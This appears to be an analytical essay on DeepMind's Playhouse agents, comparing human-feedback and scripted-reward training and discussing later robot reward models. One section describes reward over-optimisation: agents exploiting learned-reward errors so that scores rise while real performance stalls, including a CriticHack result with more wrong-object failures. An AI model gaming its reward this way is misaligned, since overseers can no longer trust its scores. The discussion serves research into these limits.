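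The scripted-reward agent's high scores are weaker evidence because it was tested on the tasks it had trained on. They show that the training worked and that a network of this kind could learn the tasks. The team included these scores and human scores as a reference for the other agents. The team doesn't state in the paper's text whether the scripted-reward agent beat the human-feedback agent on each task.

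The scripted-reward agent's problem appeared when people wrote the requests. A developer with only the scripted results would have had no reason to suspect it.

### The harder test suite

The new STS had 162 scenarios. Each agent continued every scenario ten times, producing 1,620 recordings for people to judge. The human-feedback agent did significantly better than the BC agent. It also beat a larger BC agent with 165 million parameters, more than twice its size.

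The larger agent was a demanding comparison, because the best agent in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, six months earlier, was an imitation agent with the same number of parameters. The two large agents may have differed in design, but the result suggests that human feedback produced gains that the team hadn't obtained by making the network bigger.

If all 1,620 recordings were independent, a score near 50% would have a typical chance error of a little over one percentage point. But the ten attempts at each request have a lot in common. If an agent always succeeded or always failed at a given request, there would in effect be only 162 observations, and the typical error would be about four points. The actual error is presumably somewhere in between. Comparisons between agents are more precise, because every agent faced the same requests.

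The choice of scenarios may have put the BC agent at a disadvantage. The scenarios came from episodes in which people tried to think of things the agent would struggle with, and the agents in those episodes had learned by imitation. The team describes the selection as random, but says in an appendix that it used takeovers, where a human co-pilot stepped in because the agent was failing, to find candidate scenarios. If some of the 162 came from takeovers, an imitation agent had already failed at them. The gap between the BC agent and the human-feedback agent could then be wider on this suite than on ordinary requests.

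The team also doesn't say whether it kept these 162 episodes out of the human-feedback agent's practice, as it kept the first suite's scenarios out of training. This is probably a minor problem, since the agent earned about as much modelled reward on held-out recordings as on those it practised with. Neither problem affects the live evaluation, where people made up new requests and the human-feedback agent still scored higher.

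The scripted-reward agent scored poorly on this suite. The team's written account gives no percentage and doesn't rank the agent against the BC agent. If the scripted-reward agent started from the BC agent, as its label suggests, a lower score than the BC agent's would mean that training on the six tasks had damaged skills it already had, while a similar score would mean only that the training hadn't helped with anything else.

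DeepMind still had the first suite but reports no result on it for the scripted-reward agent, so it is also unclear how that agent would have handled easier requests.

### Live evaluation

With people giving the instructions and judging the results, the human-feedback agent succeeded 89% of the time.

The paper gives two slightly different figures for this as a share of the human success rate. The figure is 93% in the results section and the caption of the opening figure, but 92% in the overview and the caption of the live-evaluation chart. Google DeepMind also uses 92% in its plain-language account. The difference may just be rounding, since a ratio close to 92.5% could be reported as either number. The human rate works out at about 96% if the ratio is 93% and about 97% if it is 92%.

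The agent's success rate was about seven percentage points lower than people's. It failed at 11% of requests, nearly three times as many as people, who failed at about 4%.

The BC agent did significantly worse, but the text doesn't include its score. DeepMind (2021) reported a live success rate of just over 70% for MIA, the imitation agent on which the BC agent was based. That figure is only a rough guide to the size of the gain, because the 2022 BC agent had a larger network and the two tests took place at different times. People also tend to give weaker agents easier instructions, so the live result may understate how much the human-feedback agent improved on the BC agent.

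DeepMind's main claim about the scripted-reward agent needs correction. The team writes that agents trained on scripted rewards "struggle when interacting with humans" and cites the STS chart as evidence, but during the STS raters only watch recordings and nobody interacts with an agent.

Google DeepMind published no live score for the scripted-reward agent. The team's chart of the live results shows bars for people, the human-feedback agent and the BC agent. The study supports only the claim that the scripted-reward agent did badly on difficult requests written by people, as judged by people who watched its attempts.

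The scripted-reward agent probably would have done badly in live evaluation too, since there is no obvious reason it would follow typed requests from a live person when it couldn't follow them in recorded scenarios. Still, a poor score on this suite doesn't guarantee a poor live score. Agents that practised with a learned setter did worse on these scenarios than those that practised with replayed setters, but just as well live. People might also have given the scripted-reward agent simpler instructions once they saw it struggling, and some of those could have resembled the six tasks it knew.

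The larger BC agent has no published live score either, probably because the 165-million-parameter agent in the May 2022 study was too slow to play with people in real time.

### How quickly the agents finished

The human-feedback agent also took less time to succeed than the BC agent, both on the STS and with people. In live evaluation, the team measured the time from the setter's instruction until the setter judged the task complete. The improvement was clearest on instructions.

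The charts show the cumulative percentage of successes against time, which mixes speed with success. If two agents always take exactly 20 seconds when they succeed, but one succeeds at 80% of requests and the other at 60%, their curves will stand at 80% and 60% after 20 seconds, although neither agent is faster. To compare speed alone, one could measure how long each agent takes to reach half of its final total, or compare their times only on tasks that both completed. The team separately states that the human-feedback agent needed less time per interaction, so more successes don't fully explain the difference.

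A stronger agent may even look slower than it is in such a comparison, because the extra tasks it completes are likely to be harder than average and take longer, which raises its average time.

The result fits how the two agents were trained. The BC agent learned to copy people's pauses along with their actions, and the cloning loss doesn't favour finishing early. The human-feedback agent trained on discounted rewards, so a reward counted for less the later it came. Google DeepMind describes a similar limit in agents trained by imitation, which didn't reliably take shortcuts or handle objects more skilfully than an average player.

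Each STS continuation lasts for a fixed time, so faster agents might also succeed more often. If the BC agent needed five more seconds after the recording stopped to put the mug under the table, raters would not see it succeed. Part of the human-feedback agent's higher score could therefore come from reaching the same result sooner. In the May 2022 study, many of the better agents were also faster.

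### Larger and smaller networks

The team repeated the comparison with agents of 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. It mainly varied the depth of the image network and the width of the transformer and memory (how many numbers they use to represent each item). The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so halving the width cut the 71 million parameters to about a quarter, and increasing it by half slightly more than doubled them.

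It was unclear beforehand whether larger networks would help. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples or recorded actions, larger models usually improve predictably if they have enough data. Researchers had seen this much less often in reinforcement learning where the agent gathers its own experience, partly because many of the standard environments offer little variety. The Playhouse agents combined imitation with practice for a learned reward, so a larger network could have helped with only one of them.

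The team tested each size on two scripted tasks, Colour for questions and Position for instructions, and on the STS. The human-feedback agent beat the BC agent at every size, so human feedback did more than make up for a small network. Its scores also rose with each increase in size and showed no sign of reaching a limit. Four sizes are too few to establish a precise law relating size to score, or to predict how a much larger agent would do.

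The team scaled the BC agent, the reward model and the human-feedback agent together, so the experiment can't show where the benefit of size came from. The largest human-feedback agent had a better starting point, a larger network and perhaps a more accurate reward. To separate these effects, the team could have trained agents of different sizes on the same reward model.

For practical purposes, the most useful result may be that the 71-million-parameter human-feedback agent beat the 165-million-parameter BC agent. A larger network needs more computation every time it acts. Human feedback adds work during training, when people have to mark episodes and computers have to run the reward model. After training, the agent doesn't need the reward model, so it can act about as quickly as a BC agent of the same size. The result doesn't show that human feedback takes less work and computation overall,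 since the larger BC agent needed none of the five million marks.

### Bigger gains on instructions than on questions

The team reports that, in the scaling results, human feedback helped significantly more on tasks where the agent had to move or handle something than on tasks where it had to speak.

The overall STS score mostly reflects performance on instructions, which make up roughly three-quarters of the 162 requests; only about 40 are questions. A suite with equal numbers of each would probably have shown a smaller improvement.

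Some of the difference could come from the tests. The Colour script rejects some reasonable answers, and weak agents can score fairly well on many questions by guessing, which leaves less room for improvement.

The training probably contributed too, because the team gave reinforcement learning less weight and cloning more weight for speech than for movement. This probably kept the agent's speech closer to what people said in the recordings.

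Partial progress is also harder for the reward model to detect when an agent answers a question. An agent fetching a duck can earn reward for partial progress, which guides it even if it never finishes. An agent that answers "three" when there are four chairs may have looked in the right room and overlooked one chair behind a table, but a negative reward for the answer does little to show which chair it missed.

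## Why did agents trained on scripted rewards fail on human requests?

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's team writes that agents trained on the six scripted tasks score poorly on the Standardised Test Suite (STS) "presumably because they cannot generalize to the variety of human interactions" in its scenarios. The team's experiments don't test this explanation.

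The explanation is plausible, but "variety" could refer to the tasks people set, the words they use or what they count as success. The agent may also have lost skills it had at the start, which would be a different kind of failure. The table lists four possible causes and the results we would expect from each.

| Possible cause | What the agent's STS results should look like |
|---|---|
| The six tasks cover few of the skills people ask for | Good at lifting, counting and the like, bad at towers, rows and handing things over |
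| Template wording differs from human wording | Bad even at lifting and counting, but better if someone retypes the request as a template |
| The program's idea of success differs from a person's | Near misses, such as a mug left beside the table instead of under it |
| Narrow training eroded what imitation had taught | Worse than the BC agent, even on requests unlike any of the six tasks |

More than one of these explanations could be true. DeepMind charts the agent's overall score and its separate scores for instructions and questions, but gives no finer breakdown. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes a category tag on every scenario in the STS, so the team could probably have checked some of these predictions by sorting its existing ratings by category.

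### How many requests resemble the six tasks

By a rough count, 33 of the 162 requests printed in the 2022 paper ask for the same thing as one of the six templates. Ten ask the agent to count something, seven to lift something, six to name a colour, five to go or stand somewhere and four to say whether something exists. Only one matches the Position template, by asking for an object to go "next to" another. Another 29 or so ask the agent to put things somewhere, but nearly always on, in or under something. Counting these as Position requests would raise the total to about 62.

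An agent that always succeeded at these requests and always failed at the rest would score 20% on the strict count and 38% on the generous one. Poor coverage alone could therefore produce a low score, even if the agent understood people perfectly.

The other 100 requests include the ones for rows, towers and triangles. About 15 others involve touching, pushing or hitting one object with another, 17 are to bring or hand something over, and 11 are questions about where something is.

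About half of the questions match a template, but only about one in ten instructions do on the strict count. If poor template coverage is the main cause of the failures, the agent's performance should have dropped less on questions than on instructions. That pattern alone wouldn't confirm the coverage explanation, because guessing also helps with questions.

Evidence from the Playhouse suggests that an agent which can lift objects and put them down may not work out how to build a tower. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the imitation agent MIA could pick things up and move them, but it could not "clear" a table until people demonstrated it, because nobody had used that command in its training recordings. It also needed demonstrations, though less than 12 hours of them, to deal with a new object, a drum.

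Training on many kinds of request seems to help with individual tasks. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* compared agents trained on recordings of one kind of request with an agent trained on all kinds. The agent trained on all kinds did as well or better on each of the six scripted tasks. This fits the team's finding that recordings of other requests helped an agent learn to position objects.

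These agents learned by imitation, so the experiments don't show that broader practice would have helped the scripted-reward agent as much. An earlier paper, *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019), provides similar evidence from reinforcement learning. Its agents carried out some instructions they had never received in training, though far fewer than an adult could, and the paper suggests that richer surroundings lead to stronger generalisation.

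The scripted-reward agent's label suggests that it started from the BC agent, which had learned from recordings of people building towers and handing things over. A lack of further practice would explain why the agent didn't improve at these requests, but not a score below the BC agent's.

### Where the program's idea of success could mislead

The program's rule could hurt performance most on the 29 requests to put things on, in or under something. If the 2022 reward kept the 2020 rule for Position, an agent that had brought a mug within a metre of a table had no reason to learn to put it underneath, or even to let go of it. A rater who saw the agent stop there after "Place the mug under the table of living room" would mark the attempt as a failure.

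On other tasks, the program's results would mostly match the raters' judgments. For example, anyone would agree that a boat more than a metre off the floor is in the air. For questions, the program's criteria were often stricter than people's, so an agent that met them would usually satisfy a person too.

This cause could therefore account for failures on perhaps a fifth of the suite, which is too little to explain a very low score. DeepMind could have checked it with little effort by showing raters the scripted episodes the program had passed. If raters rejected many of the Position episodes and few of the others, the rule would be at fault.

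### Whether the agent forgot what it knew

A neural network that trains on new tasks often gets worse at old ones, because the updates change parameters that the old tasks relied on. The six tasks use a tiny part of what the BC agent had learned, and they don't reward it for keeping the rest, such as the ability to recognize a triangle.

Continued imitation should have protected against this failure. If the team kept the behavioral cloning (BC) loss at full strength, the agent should have stayed fairly close to the BC agent on requests outside the six tasks.

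The scripted-reward agent could still have become somewhat worse at human requests, because cloning covers only situations that people reached, while the scripted reward changes what the agent does in its own practice. The two might have conflicted over speech, for example. The human-feedback agent needed a special penalty to keep it from changing how often it spoke. In three of the six scripted tasks, speaking is the only way to earn reward, so an agent without that penalty might have started answering when someone wanted it to fetch a cushion.

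The most useful missing number is the gap between the scripted-reward agent and the BC agent on the STS, excluding requests that resemble the six tasks.

### What happens when only the wording changes

Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), also at DeepMind, measured the effect of wording alone in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. They trained agents in a simulated room four metres square, with three small objects, a bed and a tray. A program typed a request such as "Put a train on the bed" and gave a reward of one if the train came to rest on the bed and the agent had let go of it. If the agent put the wrong object on the bed or tray, the episode ended with no reward.

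To collect human wording, the researchers showed people a room with one red object and one white one, and asked them to tell somebody, without mentioning the colours, to put the red object on the white one. The program had a record of which two objects the person meant, so it could score the agent's response without interpreting the sentence. People typed things like "Keep the cup in atub" and "place the rail on tthe bed". Their requests contained 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates.

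| How the agent processed language | Success on templates | Success on people's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words, learned from scratch | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Parts of words, learned from scratch | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Parts of words, with artificial typos in training | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| BERT with an extra trained layer | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| BERT with an extra trained layer and artificial typos | 0.98 | 0.70 |
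| Putting a random object in a random place | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The task and the rule for success were the same in both columns, so wording explains nearly all of the fall in success rate from 0.99 to 0.36. A few people also misidentified an object, which no agent could be expected to correct. Random choice succeeds one time in six, because there are three objects and two places to put them. The first agent's margin over random choice was less than a quarter as large when people wrote the requests.

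BERT is a network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so it represents "cup" and "mug" in similar ways before the agent starts training. The artificial typos replaced each character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard 1% of the time, so about one in five requests as long as "Put a train on the bed" contained an error.

With both, the agent succeeded on 70% of people's requests. Five human testers managed only 69%, because some requests were unclear and some objects were hard to recognise. The agent had trained only on template sentences and a program's reward, so a scripted reward doesn't in itself prevent an agent from understanding people.

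The experiment also gives some support to the idea of forgetting. Hill and colleagues froze BERT's parameters because they expected training them for so long on 19 words would overfit them to the templates. They did train the extra layer, and without artificial typos, the agent with this layer did slightly worse on people's requests than one that averaged BERT's output (0.43 against 0.49). They suspected that the layer had adapted too closely to the templates. DeepMind doesn't mention freezing any part of the Playhouse agent's language system.

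The wording of human requests probably hurt the scripted-reward agent less than it hurt the agent in the table's first row. If the scripted-reward agent started from the BC agent, it had already learned from hundreds of thousands of human requests, including ones with mistakes. But the STS requests are also harder to interpret than those of Hill and colleagues, who asked people to name the object without describing it. The STS includes "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom". *ALFWorld* (2020), which trained agents in text games and then tested them in a simulated home, lists people's wording of goals as an added difficulty.

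### Two agents that differ in two ways

Even if we knew which of the four causes mattered most, the comparison still wouldn't show that human judgement makes a better reward. The two agents differed in the source of the reward and in what they practised, and DeepMind trained only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Program's reward | Reward learned from human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Six template tasks | Scripted-reward agent | No such agent |
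| People's recorded requests | No such agent | Human-feedback agent |

Write S(reward, practice) for an agent's score on the STS. The gap between the two agents that exist is then the sum of two effects:

S(learned, people's) − S(program, six) = [S(learned, six) − S(program, six)] + [S(learned, people's) − S(learned, six)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the reward while the agent still practises the six tasks, and the second is the effect of changing what it practises while the reward stays the same. Both contain S(learned, six), the score of an agent that DeepMind didn't train.

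Suppose the human-feedback agent scored 60% and the scripted-reward agent 20% (invented figures). The missing agent would combine the human-feedback reward with the scripted-reward agent's practice. If it would have scored 25%, the reward accounts for 5 points of the 40-point gap and the practice for 35. If it would have scored 55%, the reward accounts for 35 points and the practice for 5.

Two of DeepMind's other experiments suggest that both practice and reward matter. Each changed only one of them, and scores on the hard STS scenarios fell both times. In the first, agents practised with a learned setter instead of recorded ones. In the second, they were trained with a reward model that predicted raters' marks directly. But both rewards used in the second experiment came from human marks, so it doesn't show how a program's reward would compare.

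DeepMind also trained agents with human feedback on a single kind of request, building towers. These agents are fairly close to the missing one because they combine a learned reward with narrow practice. But DeepMind tested them only on towers. Testing them on the full STS would have shown whether narrow practice is harmful even when people supply the judgements.

### The reply that this is the point

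A defender of the comparison could answer that the two differences are linked. Nobody could write a program to score every request people make in the Playhouse, so a team that relies on scripts has to train its agents on a limited set of tasks. Human feedback lets agents train on anything that people can judge. The wider range of training would then be a benefit of human feedback, and it would be odd to remove it from the comparison.

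This is a good reply to the question of which method to use. It supports the claim that human feedback made more kinds of practice possible, but not that a reward learned from human judgement gives a better signal than a good script for the same task, such as lifting.

It also assumes that six tasks are a fair sample of what scripts can do. DeepMind had written those scripts to test agents and had no need to cover as much as possible. Scripts for putting things on, in and under other things, or for touching one object with another, would have been fairly easy to add, since the simulator tracks where everything is.

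Training the human-feedback agent also took far more human work. If raters spent about as long on each of the 364,690 episodes as the episode lasted, they worked for around 30,000 hours, or 15 years full-time. This estimate is rough, because raters could skip through the video but also had to stop and mark it. The same money would pay for many more than six scripts, even if a programmer costs several times as much as a rater. A fairer practical comparison would give both methods the same budget.

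### Experiments that would separate the causes

The missing comparison is an agent trained on the six template tasks with the learned reward. Narrow practice would be the main problem if this agent did as badly on the STS as the scripted-reward agent, but the source of the reward would matter more if it came close to the human-feedback agent. The reward model could presumably score a template instruction like "Lift a duck", because the human requests it learned from included enough simple ones.

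DeepMind could also have filled part of the other empty cell. A person could label a recorded request such as "Lift boat in pantry" with Lift as the task and the boat as the target, and the program could then apply its usual rule. Hill and colleagues used the same idea when they had people describe a goal already defined in the program.

Six of the 25 prompts that DeepMind gave to people instructing agents closely match the six scripted tasks. If people received all the prompts equally often, about a quarter of the prompted requests would be suitable for comparing the two rewards. The team could train one agent on those requests with the program's score and another on the same requests, in the same houses, with the learned reward. Any consistent difference between the agents would come from the reward. This is probably the best test of whether human judgement itself helps, and it would need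 labels but no new scripts.

To test the effect of task coverage, the team could increase the number of scripted tasks from 6 to 12 and then 24, and score each agent on every type of request. If an agent needs practice at each skill, a script for making rows should help it make rows and do little for other requests. If broad practice has a more general effect, as the Playroom results suggest, the agent should also get better at building towers.

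Wording is easier to test, because the agent doesn't have to be retrained. A researcher could replace the request in an STS scenario, for example by changing "Lift the mini chair in playroom" to "Lift a chair" in a house with only one chair. If the agent then succeeded much more often, the original wording was the obstacle. Training an agent on the six tasks with people's wording would then show whether more varied language fixes the problem.

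To test for forgetting, the team could save copies of the agent during scripted training and run each on the STS. If the scores started at the BC agent's level and kept falling, that would be hard to explain without forgetting. Repeating the training with different weights on the cloning loss would show how well imitation protects the agent from forgetting.

All of these agents should have several training runs, since two runs with identical settings can end up with different scores.

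### Evidence from newer robot models

Researchers now ask a similar question about vision-language-action models. These networks take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it on robot demonstrations. They can train it further with more demonstrations (a form of behavioural cloning) or by reinforcement learning, typically with a reward based on a simulator's check of whether the robot succeeded.

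*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on further demonstrations, using pick-and-place tasks. Reinforcement learning did better on objects and containers absent from this training and on instructions with different phrasing. It also did better at carrying out the movements. The two methods were about equal when the researchers changed the table or covered the image with unfamiliar textures.

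Training with a reward on a narrow kind of task made the model more robust to new wording, although the Playhouse result might suggest the opposite. This training also required far more resources. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off and studies a mixture of the two methods.

The agents' different starting points probably matter a great deal. A model trained on much of the internet already represents "mug" and "cup" as similar before the robot training begins, as BERT did in the experiment by Hill and colleagues. The Playhouse agent had 71 million parameters and had learned its words from Playhouse recordings. Hill and colleagues also tested only pick-and-place tasks, so their results show transfer to new words and objects but not to other kinds of task.

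Some programmed rewards need fewer hand-written rules. *VLA-RFT* (2025) trained a network to predict what a robot's camera would see after each action, then used those predictions to let the robot model practise. It based the reward on how the predicted result compared with a reference that achieved the goal, so nobody had to define a distance for "near". The model outperformed strong baselines trained on demonstrations in fewer than 400 training steps. But this kind of reward needs an example of success for each goal, which a stranger's request doesn't include.

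In navigation, a program can often score how well an agent follows human instructions, because people wrote them for routes the program already knows. *VLN-R1* (2025) trained models to follow such instructions, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. After the second stage, a model with 2 billion parameters performed about as well as one with 7 billion. The training also carried over from one collection of route instructions to another with little additional data. Here too, people worded the instructions in varied ways, but every instruction was to go somewhere.

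The closest recent test of transfer to new tasks is *VLRLA* (2026), which happens to use six training tasks as well. Its authors trained a robot model on records of reinforcement learning on those six simulated tasks, so that it could learn to improve from its own attempts during use. They then tested it on the same six and on six new ones:

| | Average gain in success rate over the starting model |
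|---|---|
| Six tasks used in training | 17.6 percentage points |
| Six new tasks | 7.3 percentage points |

*VLRLA*'s model improved on all 12 tasks, and its gain on new tasks was about 40% of its gain on familiar ones, so training on six tasks can evidently help with others. But the model adapts to a new task by using feedback on its attempts, including reward. The scripted-reward agent in the Playhouse got no such feedback during the STS. Providing it would have required a program that could score, for example, a triangle of cushions.

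## What limits did the learned reward have, and have later agents overcome them?

The reward learned from people's marks improved DeepMind's agents, but it had four weaknesses. It was reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters had already seen, an agent could learn to exploit its errors, it favoured quick gains over longer plans, and people had to make millions of marks to produce it. Later work has greatly reduced the human labour, but reward models from 2026 still have the other three problems.

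### Behaviour that no rater has seen

A reward model learns from recordings of particular players, but an improving agent gets into situations those players rarely reached. For example, if the imitation agents hardly ever got a third object onto a tower, raters had few chances to mark good and bad ways of adding a fourth. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls such a reward model "local" because it is useful only near the agent's current behaviour. People can remedy this by continuing to mark new episodes as the agent changes.

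DeepMind tried this on one task, building towers:

1. People asked the BC agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes. They chose the details, such as which objects to use and where to build.
2. Raters marked these episodes. The team trained a reward model on the marks and used it to train a first human-feedback agent.
3. People gave the first agent the same kind of request in another 66,000 episodes, which raters also marked.
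4. The team updated the reward model using both sets of episodes and trained a second agent with it.

On a version of the STS made only of tower requests, the first agent beat the BC agent, and the second beat both the first agent and people.

The second agent, like the first, started from the BC agent's parameters, so it didn't start with the benefit of the first agent's training. Its advantage probably came from the new episodes. But the updated reward model was trained on more than twice as many episodes as the original, and the extra data might have helped even if it had all come from the BC agent. To separate the effect of having more episodes from the effect of which agent produced them, the team could have collected another 66,000 episodes with the BC agent and compared the results.

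Beating people is also less impressive than it sounds, because people were sometimes careless when they took the first STS.

The trial covered a single task and used 121,000 episodes, about a third of the number that raters marked for all other kinds of request combined. Repeating it for each of the 25 prompts that DeepMind gave to people instructing agents would take about three million episodes.

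DeepMind also ran early experiments on a question task, "Name objects", but the paper's sentence about them is missing its verb, so the result is missing too. The trial probably went less well than the one with towers, because the rest of the sentence refers to the finding that reinforcement learning helped less with questions than with instructions.

Newer reward models need much less data for each task because they first learn from a lot of other video. Nie and colleagues trained theirs on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and videos of people handling objects. They then adapted it to each real-robot task with ten recordings, five successful and five flawed. After 30 minutes of training, robots using this reward succeeded 60% of the time on three insertion tasks, compared with 23% for robots rewarded only for finishing.

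They still had to adapt the model to each task. Extra training on successes and failures from other tasks raised success by only two to three percentage points on ten simulated tasks. Each robot also had one fixed goal, so these results don't show that ten recordings would be enough for an agent that takes requests from strangers.

### When the score rises and the behaviour doesn't improve

Reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that the model wrongly predicts people would approve of. If training continues for long enough, the score may keep rising while people's opinion of the agent stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

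This can happen even if the reward model's errors average out to zero. Suppose an agent can carry out a request in 100 ways that people would find equally good, and the model's utility for each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring way will have an error of about +1.25 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model would then predict that 78% of raters prefer it to a typical alternative, when in fact they would be evenly split. With 1,000 ways to choose from, the average error of the highest-scoring one rises to about +1.6, so an agent that searches more widely tends to find larger errors.

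In this example, the agent wastes effort but does no harm. If some of the 1,000 ways are bad, a large enough error could give one of them the highest score.

The agent earned similar modelled reward on training and held-out episodes, but this doesn't rule out over-optimisation, because the same reward model scored both sets. If the model overvalued waving a duck near a shelf, for example, the agent could earn the extra reward as easily in a new house as in one it had trained in.

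The better evidence is that people preferred the resulting agent, so any over-optimisation hadn't cancelled out the gains by the time DeepMind tested it. Over-optimisation may still have reduced those gains, and longer training could have made it worse. DeepMind could have checked by asking people to judge saved copies of the agent from different points in training, but the only independent score it charted across training was for the scripted Position task.

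Later robot experiments show that the risk is real. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, describe a test called CriticHack, in which researchers trained a robot's policy against a learned reward that stayed fixed, as the Playhouse reward did during practice. The training could raise both the success rate and the number of failures in which the robot handled the wrong object.

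Successes and wrong-object errors can both rise if the robot gives up less often. For example, in 100 attempts, a robot might succeed 50 times, pick up the wrong object 10 times and pick up nothing 40 times. After training, it might succeed 70 times, pick up the wrong object 20 times and pick up nothing 10 times. Its success rate is much higher, but someone who thinks breaking the wrong object is worse than leaving a chore unfinished might prefer the original robot.

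Liang and colleagues also cite an experiment on a real robot in which human evaluators rejected unsafe behaviour and behaviour that only superficially resembled the task, but learned reward models scored both too highly.

### A necessary step backwards

If an agent is asked to build a tower with the red book at the bottom, and the book is already underneath two toys, it has to take the toys off first. But when raters usually mark dismantling things as a mistake, the agent may learn to leave the toys where they are.

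DeepMind acknowledges this danger. Raters may concentrate on what is easy to judge in the moment, and the IBT model gives every mark equal weight. The model also doesn't compare two moments when there are both positive and negative marks between them. It would therefore never directly compare the finished tower with the original pile, so it can't learn from that episode that the setback was worthwhile. The discount factor makes this worse by shrinking later gains.

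DeepMind suggests asking people to judge longer stretches of an interaction. But each episode would then yield fewer judgements, and the agent would have less guidance between them.

Most recent reward models for robots estimate progress, meaning how far along a task is. They differ in what they measure it by, and Liang and colleagues explain how this affects their response to a useful retreat. Their example is a robot that pulls back to get a better grip:

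| What the progress score depends on | How the score may respond when the robot pulls back |
|---|---|
| Similarity to an image of the finished task | It may fall, because the scene looks less like the goal |
| Time elapsed in successful demonstrations | It may rise, whether or not pulling back helps |
| Steps left in a plan that the model writes out | It may rise, if the plan includes getting a better grip |

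A written plan looks like the most promising of these for the red book. ProcVLM, one of the models in the survey, lists the remaining actions, then uses the list to estimate progress. The list could include removing the toys. But if the list is wrong, the score will rise smoothly as the robot carries out the wrong plan.

Many models learn to estimate progress from successful demonstrations, so their examples of failure must come from elsewhere. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes several methods, including ReWiND, which plays recordings backwards, and Robometer, which combines estimates of progress with judgements about which of two whole recordings is better. But reversed video is a poor substitute for a real accident, because a dropped cup doesn't look like a reversed video of someone picking it up. The Playhouse reward had an advantage here because raters had marked thousands of real mistakes.

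Liang and colleagues tested 27 models and other evaluation methods on 1,117 videos of real robots to see whether progress scores follow the state of the task or just the passage of time. The videos included cases where a robot moved without achieving anything, put an object in the wrong place, or completed a step and then undid it. When the state of the task and elapsed time diverged, most methods' scores followed elapsed time. Robo-Dopamine, which compares two moments and gives a positive or negative score for the change, detected fewer than half of the cases where a robot lost progress.

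So these models often have the opposite fault to the one DeepMind feared, which was that the IBT reward might penalize a useful retreat. A model whose scores track elapsed time might reward a retreat that doesn't help. It's unclear how IBT would do on these videos, because the survey covers only evaluators that draw on large pretrained models, and IBT doesn't.

Nie and colleagues' method is closer to IBT than most because it also compares moments within one recording and rewards the change in a learned score. They cite none of the Playhouse papers, so they probably arrived at the idea independently. The other recent models do not clearly derive from IBT either.

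Their labels give more information about setbacks. When a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the label marks the moments before the drop, during the setback and after the recovery. Training pushes the score during the setback below the scores before and after it. The rules also define a setback more narrowly than DeepMind's did. A failed grasp doesn't count, because the robot hadn't yet made any progress to lose.

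The way they turn scores into rewards also helps with necessary steps backwards. DeepMind's reward was U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ). If p is predicted progress and γ the discount factor, Nie and colleagues use

rₜ = task reward + γ × pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

The extra γ looks minor, but it changes the discounted total. Over T steps, the progress terms add up to

(γp₁ − p₀) + γ(γp₂ − p₁) + … + γ^(T−1) × (γp_T − p_{T−1}) = γ^T × p_T − p₀

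All the scores in between cancel out. Nie and colleagues also set the progress score to zero once the task has ended, which leaves only −p₀, a value the robot can't change because it depends on the starting point. A detour that temporarily lowers progress therefore doesn't reduce the total reward, though it delays the reward for finishing. A penalty in the wrong place can still slow learning, because the robot has to discover that the detour is worthwhile.

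DeepMind couldn't simply have added the discount factor, γ, to the change in utility. The Playhouse had no separate task reward, so the change in utility had to define the agent's goal as well as measure its progress. With a γ of 0.96 and a five-minute episode, γ^T is practically zero, so the agent's total discounted reward would have been about the same whatever it did. The method used by Nie and colleagues works because something else determines whether the robot has finished. Determining that is the hard part when the task is a stranger's request.

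### The cost of human marks

Raters made 5.1 million marks for the Playhouse reward. One way to need fewer is to start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on huge numbers of images and texts. Such a model might be able to recognize when something is "next to the sofa" before it is trained on any Playhouse recordings.

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* tested this in 2023 with Flamingo, a DeepMind model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers cut STS recordings into short clips, reduced each clip to eight frames and asked a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They trained Flamingo to answer yes or no using raters' verdicts on 546,887 recordings of instructions, updating the parts that process images and leaving the language parts unchanged. They counted an episode as a success if the model answered yes for any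 clip.

For comparison, they used a success detector that others had designed specifically for the STS. It looked at 32 frames from the whole episode and learned its words from the Playhouse data alone. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%:

| Test recordings | Purpose-built model | Flamingo after training |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings like those used in training | 80.6% | 83.4% |
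| New agents on familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents on new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Human raters reach about 88% because they sometimes disagree. Both models came fairly close to that on familiar tasks, even for agents that weren't in their training data. This is mildly reassuring about the first weakness of the Playhouse reward, although none of those agents had been trained to maximize these models' scores.

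On new tasks, such as arranging objects in a square when the training recordings had included only other shapes, the purpose-built model did no better than chance. Flamingo did somewhat better but was still wrong about 40% of the time, averaged across successes and failures. Without training on Playhouse recordings, Flamingo was also close to chance. So in 2023, using a vision-language model didn't remove the need for human judgements.

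General models have improved a lot since then. *TOPReward* (2026) uses existing video-language models with no further training. It measures the probability the model assigns to the task being complete, rather than asking the model for a progress score. On measures of progress, this was competitive with a reward model trained for the purpose.

Specialised training still helped at the start of 2026. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings of real robots, and the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate. It beat much larger general models, whose accuracy varied widely between types of robot and scene. In the November 2026 tests by Liang and colleagues, the best models could rank finished attempts well enough to pick out the good ones. But none of the models indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment, so they would score an attempt even if the robot's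 arm had blocked the view.

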